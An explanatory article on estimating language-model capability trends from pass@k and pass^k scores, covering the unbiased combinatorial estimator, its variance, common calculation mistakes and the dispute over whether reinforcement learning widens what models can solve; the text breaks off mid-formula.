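# Estimating capability trends from pass@k scores on reasoning and coding benchmarks

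## Pass rates, repeated attempts and capability trends

Developers and outside testers often measure a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems and a rule for marking the answers. They sample one or more answers to each problem, and a program marks each answer as passed or failed. The share that pass is the model's pass rate. When the model gets several attempts at each problem, testers usually report pass@k (read "pass at k"), the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Forecasters fit curves to these scores to estimate how fast capability is growing and what a larger or later model will be able to do.

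### How a pass/fail benchmark works

A typical coding problem comes from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that OpenAI released in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes one in which the model must write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers in even positions. Positions count from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 5 + 7 = 12. The model receives the function's opening line and a description with a few examples, and writes the rest. A program then runs the function on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. The code passes if all its outputs are correct, however it is written, and fails otherwise.

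Mathematics benchmarks mostly grade the final answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of problems from school competitions. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. Two yellows make one pair and two different colours make six, so the answer is 7. The model writes out a solution and puts its result in a marked box. A program compares that result with the reference answer, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and ignores the working.

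The grader is the program or rule that decides whether an answer passes, and a pass means only that the grader accepted the answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) point out that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. A correct answer can also fail because the reference solution is wrong, as in one problem printed in the paper. Tina buys 36 cans of soda for six people; three of them drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 cans in total, which leaves 14, but the reference solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11, so a model that answered 14 would fail. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2 percent of their problems contain errors that break them.

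### Success over several attempts

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The success probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given problem passes, for a fixed model, prompt, sampling setting and grader. Pass@1 is p for a single problem, and the average of p across all problems for a benchmark.

Now let the model make k attempts at one problem, with no attempt influencing another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one passes:

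pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out this derivation and then average over the problems, each with its own success probability pᵢ:

benchmark pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

A stricter measure, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that all k attempts pass. For one problem it equals p^k, and the benchmark score is again the average across problems. At k = 1, pass^k equals pass@k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which need to succeed consistently across customers.

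Both formulas work only when attempts do not affect each other. If an agent cancels an order on its first attempt, the database is different for its second, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies both measures to trials that start from a reset state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports both measures for 507 business tasks with 20 trials each.

Chen and colleagues give one model's success probabilities on three HumanEval problems as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. These problems can serve as a small benchmark to illustrate how the formulas work.

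| Problem | p = pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Add up odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Undo a cyclic scrambling of a text | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Averaging the success probabilities before computing pass@10 gives the wrong result. Putting their average, 0.36, into the single-problem formula gives 0.99, far above the true pass@10 of 0.63. Extra attempts add almost nothing on the easy problem and help only slightly on the hard one. Pass@k therefore depends on the difficulty distribution, meaning how one model's success probabilities are spread over the problems of a benchmark, and two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely at k = 100.

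The same effect works in the opposite direction for pass^k. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, passed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on one trial and about 25% on all eight trials. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have passed about 2% on all eight. The model must therefore have been almost certain to pass many of the tasks and almost certain to fail others.

### Where the metric came from

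Researchers used to judge machine-written code largely by how closely its text matched a reference program. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) ran the code instead. Its system translated pseudocode into C++ line by line, with up to 100 candidates for each line. A search then tried combinations, starting with the most probable, until a program passed the public test cases or the budget ran out. Hidden test cases were also used to check the program. The paper measured "success rate at B", the fraction of programs solved within B trials, and a budget of 100 trials raised it from 25.6% to 44.7%. These trials were steps in an ordered search, so the formula above does not describe them.

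Chen and colleagues adopted the idea, credited it to Kulal and colleagues under the name pass@k, and applied it to independent samples from Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public GitHub code. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They also found that wrong programs often scored higher on text overlap than right ones, which was a good reason to drop the older practice of scoring programs by overlap. Their paper introduced an unbiased estimator of pass@k from a finite number of samples, which became standard. Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, called the same quantity test@N that year, but pass@k became the usual name.

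### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on trends in pass rates comes from five benchmarks. The last column shows how many percentage points a score rises when a model solves one more problem in a single run.

| Benchmark | Content | Grader | Problems (N) | One problem is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average | 164 | 0.6 points |
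| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Final number | 1,319 | 0.08 points |
| MATH | School competition problems | Boxed answer | 5,000 | 0.02 points |
| AIME | Harder competition problems, new each year | Whole number from 0 to 999 | 30 per year | 3.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bug reports and requests from GitHub | Two sets of hidden unit tests | 500 | 0.2 points |

For GSM8K and MATH, the table counts only the test problems; both datasets also have a larger training set. Cobbe and colleagues round the GSM8K test set to 1,000 problems, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* gives the exact count. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is an exam for humans. According to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), each paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours. There are two papers each year.

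Unlike the other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified requires the model to work inside a large existing codebase. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two kinds of test. Some fail before the repair and must pass after it, while others pass beforehand and must still pass, so a repair that breaks something else counts as a failure. Professional developers screened the problems for fair tests and clear descriptions.

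The number of problems, N, can differ from the value in the table. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on the 484 of 500 problems that run properly on its own machines. *MARO* (2026) pools two years of AIME into 60 problems, which halves the value of each problem to 1.7 points. Schaeffer and colleagues used 128 of the thousands of MATH problems because sampling each one many times takes a lot of compute, so each problem is worth 0.8 points. A reader comparing two published scores should check that they cover the same problems.

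### Trends against attempts, compute and time

A trend in pass rates can mean a trend along any of three horizontal axes. A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to a quantity a developer can scale up (training compute, model size, data or number of attempts).

The simplest trend to collect keeps the model fixed and increases k. Schaeffer and colleagues studied data in which the negative logarithm of pass@k falls as a power law in the number of attempts:

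−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If b is 0.5, four times the attempts halve the negative natural logarithm of the pass rate. A model with a pass@10 of 37%, whose negative logarithm is about 1, would then reach 61% at 40 attempts and 78% at 160. On a log-log plot, where equal distances along either axis stand for equal multiplications, a power law is a straight line with slope −b, which makes it easy to recognise and tempting to extrapolate. The law is applied to the negative logarithm because a pass rate cannot exceed 1 and so cannot itself follow a rising power law for long.

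A second kind of trend holds k fixed and varies training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fit

−log(pass@k) = E + A · C^(−α)

where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α set the height and steepness of the decline. Because the purpose is to predict models that nobody has trained yet, they check the law by backtesting: they fit it on cheaper models and compare the forecast with the known result of the most expensive one.

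Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues extended a log-linear trend in model size and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40% on MATH. Cobbe and colleagues used what they called a naive extrapolation to estimate that reaching 80% on GSM8K would take 10^16 parameters. Far smaller models passed both scores within a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues had presented their estimate as a reason to look for better algorithms, and training methods did improve, whereas the trend in model size had held them constant.

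The third axis is the release date. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with the best open scaffold OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, or about 30 more problems. The release date doesn't itself raise scores, but compute, training methods and scaffolds all change over time, as does the chance that a model's training data included the problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of that exposure and because many of the remaining problems had faulty tests.

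Over a wide enough range, scores plotted against time or against the logarithm of compute tend to follow an S-shape, and the usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u + v·x)))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, u shifts the curve sideways and v sets its steepness. Each equal step in x multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor. With a factor of 9 per step, a score rises from 1.2% to 10%, 50%, 90% and then 98.8%. Steady progress along x therefore makes scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Chen and colleagues saw such a curve when they plotted HumanEval pass rates against the logarithm of model size.

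### Discrete, noisy and nonlinear scores

Pass rates are discrete, noisy, and nonlinear in the underlying ability, and all three properties distort any curve fitted to them.

Discreteness matters most when pass rates are near zero. With n samples on a problem and c successes, the observed rate c/n can be 0 or 1/n but nothing in between. The unscrambling problem in the small table above has a success probability of 0.005, so a tester who draws 20 samples will see no successes about 90% of the time. The resolution floor is the smallest pass rate that a given number of samples can distinguish from zero. Below it, the data cannot distinguish a model that will never solve the problem from one with a 39% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Analysts can estimate pass rates below the floor by assuming a form for the difficulty distribution. Without such an assumption, they can only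 give the range of values compatible with the data, called the identified interval.

Pass@1 scores are noisy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the largest on AIME 2024 and another small mathematics set. The 15-point figure is more plausibly a gap between extreme runs, because thirty independently sampled answers cannot give a standard deviation above 9.1 points, the value when every p is one half. Even 5 points is more than one AIME problem is worth. Averaging over runs reduces the noise only slowly. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two averages of five runs each can still differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025.

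This run-to-run scatter is within-problem variance, which comes from a model passing a problem on one run and failing it on another. Between-problem variance comes from which problems happen to be in the benchmark, so repeating the runs doesn't reduce it. A tester who wants the model's true score on exactly these problems (the fixed-benchmark target) needs to account only for within-problem variance. But forecasts about capability nearly always concern the population target, which is the model's true score on the wider class of problems the benchmark is meant to represent. Both kinds of variance affect estimates of that target.

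The nonlinearity of pass@k changes the shape of a trend even without noise. If a model's success probability on a hard problem doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, pass@1 rises by half a percentage point and pass@100 rises from 39% to 63%. If it doubles from 0.45 to 0.9 on an easier problem, pass@1 rises by 45 percentage points and pass@100 stays near 100%. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's test loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text, fell as a smooth power law in model size, while its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve. Some of the sudden jumps that researchers have called emergent abilities may come from this difference in measurement scale.

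## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

A tester cannot observe a problem's success probability p, so they must estimate pass@k from the number of answers the model produced, n, and the number that passed, c. Replacing p with c/n in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives estimates that are too low on average. The estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced removes this bias, provided that the tester draws at least k samples per problem.

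### The combinatorial estimator

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem and two of them pass. The pass@5 estimate is the chance that five of the ten, picked at random without replacement, include at least one pass. There are 252 ways to pick five solutions from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failed solutions. The other 196 include at least one pass, so the estimate is 196/252, or 77.8%.

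Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. (With two arguments in brackets, C has nothing to do with training compute.) For each problem the tester draws n samples, counts the c successes and computes

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over the N problems. At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If fewer than k samples failed, every set of k samples includes a pass and the estimate is 1. If no sample passed, the estimate is 0 for every k.

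Computing the formula literally can fail. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, and the factorial of 200 has 375 digits, while standard floating-point numbers stop near 10^308. Their code multiplies simple fractions instead:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = ∏ (1 − k/i), with i running from n − c + 1 to n

For each success, the product has one factor, the probability that the success lies outside the k chosen samples given that the earlier ones do. In the example, the first success lies outside the chosen five with probability 5/10. The second then has nine places left, four of them outside, so its probability is 4/9. The product is 2/9, which equals 56/252.

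### Why averaging over subsets removes the bias

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the sampling equals the true value. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that this estimator is unbiased. The proof starts with a score based only on the first k of the n samples, which is 1 if any of them passed and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this score is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the true pass@k. Every other group of k samples has the same expected score, so the average over all groups does too. The groups overlap, so their scores are correlated, but correlation does not affect the expected value of an average. Of the C(n, k) groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and score 0, and the rest score 1, so the average over all groups is the formula above.

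Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the failure term is

Σ [C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c)

The three binomial coefficients simplify to C(n − k, c), and a factor of (1 − p)^k comes out of the sum. The remaining terms are the binomial probabilities for n − k trials, which sum to 1. The expected failure term is therefore (1 − p)^k, the true probability that all k samples fail.

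### The bias of the plug-in estimate

Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the single-problem formula gives the plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With two successes in ten samples, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.8^5 = 67.2%, about ten points below the combinatorial estimate. If p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is also 67.2%, so the plug-in estimate is more accurate for this count. Ten samples can also produce other counts, so the table gives both estimates of pass@5 for each count, with the probability of that count when p is 0.2.

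| Successes in 10 samples | Probability | Combinatorial | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 100% | 99% or more |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 67.2% | 59.4% |

Both estimates are far too low when no sample passes. The combinatorial estimate is too high when two or more samples pass, which offsets the shortfall on average. The plug-in estimate overshoots by too little to offset it and is 7.8 points too low on average.

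The cause is that (1 − p)^k is convex in p, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. An observed rate of 0.1 gives a failure probability of 0.59, which is 0.26 above the true 0.33. An observed rate of 0.3 gives 0.17, which is only 0.16 below. Errors of equal size in c/n therefore do not cancel. Chen and colleagues describe the same fault in terms of sampling. The plug-in estimate corresponds to drawing k samples from the n with replacement, so the same failed answer can be drawn several times, and a repeat gives the model no new chance to succeed.

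This bias can create a false trend because it shrinks as n grows. When p is 0.2, the average plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 59.4% from 10 samples, 64.0% from 25 and 66.4% from 100. A tester who drew 10 samples from last year's model and 100 from this year's would, on average, report a gain of seven points even if the models were identical. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. The gap is also substantial on hard problems. For the text-unscrambling problem in HumanEval, where p is 0.005, the average plug-in estimate of pass@100 from 200 samples is 32.6%, while the true value is 39.4%.

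Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) note in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that the bias goes the other way for pass^k. The unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k samples in which every sample passed. With eight successes in ten samples, it gives a pass^5 of 22.2%, while the plug-in estimate (c/n)^k gives 32.8%. Plug-in estimates thus understate how much a model benefits from retries and overstate its consistency.

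The plug-in estimate has slightly smaller variance, and on a single problem the two methods are about equally accurate. In the example above, the root-mean-square error is 28.4 points for the plug-in estimate and 28.9 for the combinatorial estimate. Averaging over a benchmark's problems reduces the random error but not the bias, so the combinatorial estimate, which is unbiased, is usually clearly more accurate on a whole benchmark.

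### Variance and the number of samples

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. At k = 1, the variance for one problem is p(1 − p)/n, the usual value for a proportion. At k = n, there is only one group of k samples, so the estimate is 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise. Its variance is P(1 − P), where P is the true pass@n.

Between these extremes the groups overlap, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the exact variance from the overlaps. Two groups of k that share r samples contain 2k − r different samples, so both fail completely with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). With no shared samples, the probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The variance is the difference between the two, averaged over all possible overlaps:

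variance = Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

The sum runs over r from 1 to k, and the first bracket is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r samples. When p is 0.2, the formula gives the pass@5 estimate a standard deviation of 46.9 percentage points with 5 samples, 28.9 with 10 and 19.3 with 20.

Walder and Karkhanis show that when n is large, the variance is approximately k² · p · (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n. This is largest when p is 1/(2k), where it is about 0.18 · k/n. The worst-case variance therefore depends on the ratio of n to k, so it is sensible to choose n as a multiple of k. For example, a single success among n samples gives an estimate of exactly k/n, so one lucky answer raises a problem's estimate from 0 to 100% when n = k, to 50% when n = 2k and to 25% when n = 4k.

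Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend an n of at least 2k to 4k in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*. They were comparing sampling methods for diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. To check that their scores were stable, they calculated the margin of error a benchmark would have if every problem had the noisiest possible value of p. Their table includes MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

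| Benchmark | Problems | Worst-case 95% margin, n = 128, k = 32 | Worst-case 95% margin, n = 32, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | ±1.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±3.4 points | ±5.0 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | ±7.9 points | not given |

Real margins are smaller, since no benchmark consists entirely of problems at the worst value of p, and many AIME problems have a p close to zero for these models. Even so, the rule suits the larger benchmarks better than AIME, where 7.9 points is more than two problems. Fang and colleagues' method reached a pass@k of 34.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 29.2% for the best alternative, but the worst-case margin is too wide to rule out chance. These margins also leave out between-problem variance.

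In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue that pass@k often gives unstable and misleading model rankings when there are few trials. They instead rank models by a Bayesian estimate of the underlying success probability. This is reasonable for comparing how reliably models answer, but it does not measure how much retries help on hard problems.

A plot of pass@k against k can hide this noise. One set of n samples gives an estimate for every k from 1 to n, and because these estimates all reuse the same samples, the curve is smooth and rising even when n is small. A second set of samples could give an equally smooth curve several percentage points higher or lower. A power-law fit to such a curve should not treat its points as independent measurements.

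### Why k cannot exceed n

With fewer than k samples on a problem, no unbiased estimator of its pass@k exists. For example, suppose we estimate pass@2 from a single sample that passes with probability p. The estimator reports some value a if the sample fails and b if it passes, so its expected value is a(1 − p) + bp, which is linear in p. The true pass@2 is 2p − p², which is quadratic, so no choice of a and b makes the two equal for every p.

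The same argument works in general. A particular sequence of n outcomes with c passes has probability p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c), a polynomial in p of degree n. The expected value of any statistic is a weighted sum of such terms, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n. Pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. Two polynomials that agree for every p between 0 and 1 must have the same coefficients, so pass@k has no unbiased estimator when k is larger than n. Walder and Karkhanis obtain this result from a 1950 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov. The theorem also implies that every polynomial in p of degree up to n has an unbiased estimator.

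An unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k samples for each problem, so adding more problems does not help if each still has fewer than k. Crashed runs can also leave individual problems with too few samples. If the tester planned ten samples per problem but one problem has only seven usable results, there is no unbiased estimate of pass@8 for that problem, and leaving it out changes the benchmark.

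Software may give no warning when k exceeds n. A common shortcut returns 1 whenever n − c is smaller than k, which is correct as long as k is at most n. If a user requests pass@20 from ten samples, the condition holds for every problem, and the program reports 100% even if no sample passed.

Estimating pass@k for k greater than the number of samples, n, requires an assumption about the distribution of problem difficulty, and this extrapolation has its own risks. There is little reason to make this assumption when k is at most n. Tironi and colleagues took 104 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 80 recorded trials per problem, and tried to recover the 80-trial scores from smaller subsamples. They compared the combinatorial estimator with a fitted difficulty distribution on two measures, pass^k and an average of pass@1 to pass@k. The combinatorial estimator was more accurate in all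 six comparisons for k up to n, and they recommend it for that range.

### Common mistakes

The mildest mistake is to draw exactly k samples and report the share of problems with at least one pass. This estimate is unbiased but has a higher variance than an estimate from any larger number of samples. Readers can often spot the mistake because the score is always a whole number of problems divided by the total number of problems. If drawing more samples isn't practical, the tester can report a smaller k from the same data, since ten samples give a much steadier estimate of pass@5 than of pass@10.

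Pooling samples across problems causes a larger error. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the model passes the first on all ten samples and the second on none. The correct estimate of pass@5 is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%. A program that pools the results counts 10 successes in 20 samples and computes 1 − C(10, 5) / C(20, 5) = 98.4%. Both methods give 50% at k = 1, so checking pass@1 will not reveal the error. Counting the problems with at least one success is a more useful check. Problems with no successes contribute zero to the correct estimate, so it can never exceed the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

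Evaluation code for coding benchmarks can miscalculate pass@k by counting unit tests as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an implementation that set n to the number of tests and c to the number that passed, all from one submission. A submission that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Both submissions are wrong, and the second scores higher only because its problem has fewer tests. The tests all run on the same code, so their results don't show whether a new attempt would succeed.

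Jiang and colleagues measured the size of the error with three simulated agents on ten tasks, each attempted eight times. The faulty version put pass@5 between 0.96 and 0.98, while the correct one put it between 0 and 0.125. Because the agents were simulated, the experiment shows how large the error can be but not how many published scores contain it. A small trial with real code gave a similar result. A coding agent attempted each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks once and passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but fully solved only one task. Two warning signs are a pass@5 score for a system that attempted each task once and a score that changes when someone adds tests that the code already passes.

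The last mistake is drawing samples that are not independent. If a tester sets the model to always choose the most likely next word, or reuses one random seed, all n answers to a problem may be identical. In that case, c is 0 or n for every problem, and pass@k stays flat as k grows. A model that always solves some problems and never solves the others would produce the same pattern, so the tester should check whether the answers to each problem are copies of one another.

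Shared faults are harder to detect. Suppose a broken test environment fails every attempt at a certain problem on one evaluation day in five. If a tester draws all the samples for that problem on the same day, the estimated pass@k is at most 80% on average, however large k is, although attempts spread over several days would almost always include a pass. Averaging over subsets still estimates the chance of a pass among k attempts made on the same day, but the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k no longer describes that chance.

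Attempts by different agents need another formula even when they are independent. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) considers a portfolio of k agents that each try the task once. If agent m succeeds on c_m of its n runs, the estimate is

1 − ∏ (1 − c_m/n), with m running over the k agents

This estimate is unbiased, even though it resembles the plug-in estimate. Each agent's observed failure rate enters the product once, and the agents' runs are independent, so the expected value of the product is the product of the true failure rates. If one agent passed nine of its ten runs and another passed one of ten, the estimate is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91%. Pooling the 20 runs and applying the combinatorial formula at k = 2 gives 76.3%, because many of the pairs then come from the same agent.

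## Choosing the number of attempts to report

Ten samples per problem are enough to estimate pass@k and pass^k for every k from 1 to 10. The tester still has to choose which of these numbers to report, and the choice can change which of two models looks better.

### What each measure describes

Pass@1 measures typical performance, or how often someone who asks once gets an answer that passes.

Pass@k gives the share of problems a system would solve if it made k attempts and a correct one could always be recognised. A programmer with a thorough test suite can recognise a correct attempt by testing each one until one passes. Without such a check, picking one of the k answers at random gives the same expected score as pass@1. Taking the most common answer helps only on problems where the correct answer is also the most common.

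Pass^k measures consistency. It suits an agent that handles the same request many times with nobody checking the results.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimated all three measures from ten runs per agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agents below ran in different scaffolds.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
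| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Devstral-2 solved almost as many tasks on all five attempts as DeepSWE-preview solved in at least one of five. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound, which is fair here because the benchmark's tests are hidden from the agent, and an operator would need other tests to find the successful repair among five.

### How the ranking can reverse

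Suppose model A always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem with probability 0.2 on each attempt.

| k | A, pass@k | B, pass@k | A, pass^k | B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20.0% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 36.0% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 59.0% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 89.3% | 50% | 0.0% |

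Model A leads on pass@k up to k = 3, and Model B leads from k = 4. A leads on pass^k at every k. Retries help only B, because A fails the same problems on every attempt while B has some chance of solving any problem each time it tries.

The cost per attempt can matter as much as k. If an attempt by B costs a tenth as much as one by A, the fair comparison for a user with a reliable checker is B's pass@10 (89.3%) against A's pass@1 (50%).

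### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Similar crossings appear when researchers compare a model before (the "base model") and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, the model attempts problems, a grader marks the answers, and the algorithm makes passing answers more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, coding and visual reasoning benchmarks. Most of the mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. In mathematics, each base model and its trained version received the same prompt and sampling settings, and k went as high as 1,024. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set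 of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

A later experiment gives the numbers for a whole curve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. These are its scores on MATH500:

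| k | Base model | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | +13.0 |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | +0.8 |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | −2.5 |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | −3.0 |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | −3.2 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. As further evidence, they found that the problems the trained model solved on AIME 2024 were nearly a subset of those the base model solved, and that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from a stronger model scored higher than its base model at every k.

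*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports part of this view. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This explains where the gains on these problems came from, but GSM8K is too easy to show whether training can help a model solve problems that the base model almost never solves.

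One reply is that pass@k also counts correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the final answer was correct and another language model judged the written reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model led its base at every k up to 1,024. The result depends on the judge, although the team checked its reliability by hand. Flawed reasoning is also unlikely to explain every crossing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard GSM8K problems that it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also saw crossings in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck.

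Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run of about 16,000 GPU hours, covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The developers penalised large departures from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one, so the model could keep changing without becoming unstable. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Gains at k = 1 do not settle the dispute about large k. However, Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures*, cites work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

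Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that losses on some problems hide real gains on others. Their training drew eight samples per problem. A problem with one success in eight has an estimated p of 0.125, so its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but can make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 on the hard benchmarks rose above the base model's.

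They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. Part of that could be chance, because a problem with a p of 0.002 has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 samples, and a fresh set of 256 from the unchanged model would then have a 40% chance of solving it. The team's training method, which concentrates on unsolved problems, beat the base model's pass@256 by at most 0.4 points on three benchmarks and by three problems on AIME 2025. This is modest evidence that training lets the model solve a wider range of problems, but it does show that a decline at large k is avoidable.

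The training reward also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a small model a behaviour that it produced about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete successes failed, but giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised the success rate to nearly 50%. A low pass@k in the base model can therefore reflect the difficulty of getting pass/fail training started, and need not be a permanent limit.

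### Testing whether two curves really cross

Both sides of this dispute mostly took the crossings in their plots at face value. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested them statistically. For the same N problems, he estimated the difference curve

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

Separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing, because a crossing is a claim about at least two values of k and all the estimates reuse the same samples. Yang instead gave each problem a random weight, used that weight at every k, and recomputed the chance variation in the whole curve 4,000 times. This produces a band that should contain the entire true curve with 95% confidence:

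estimated D(k) ± q · SE(k)

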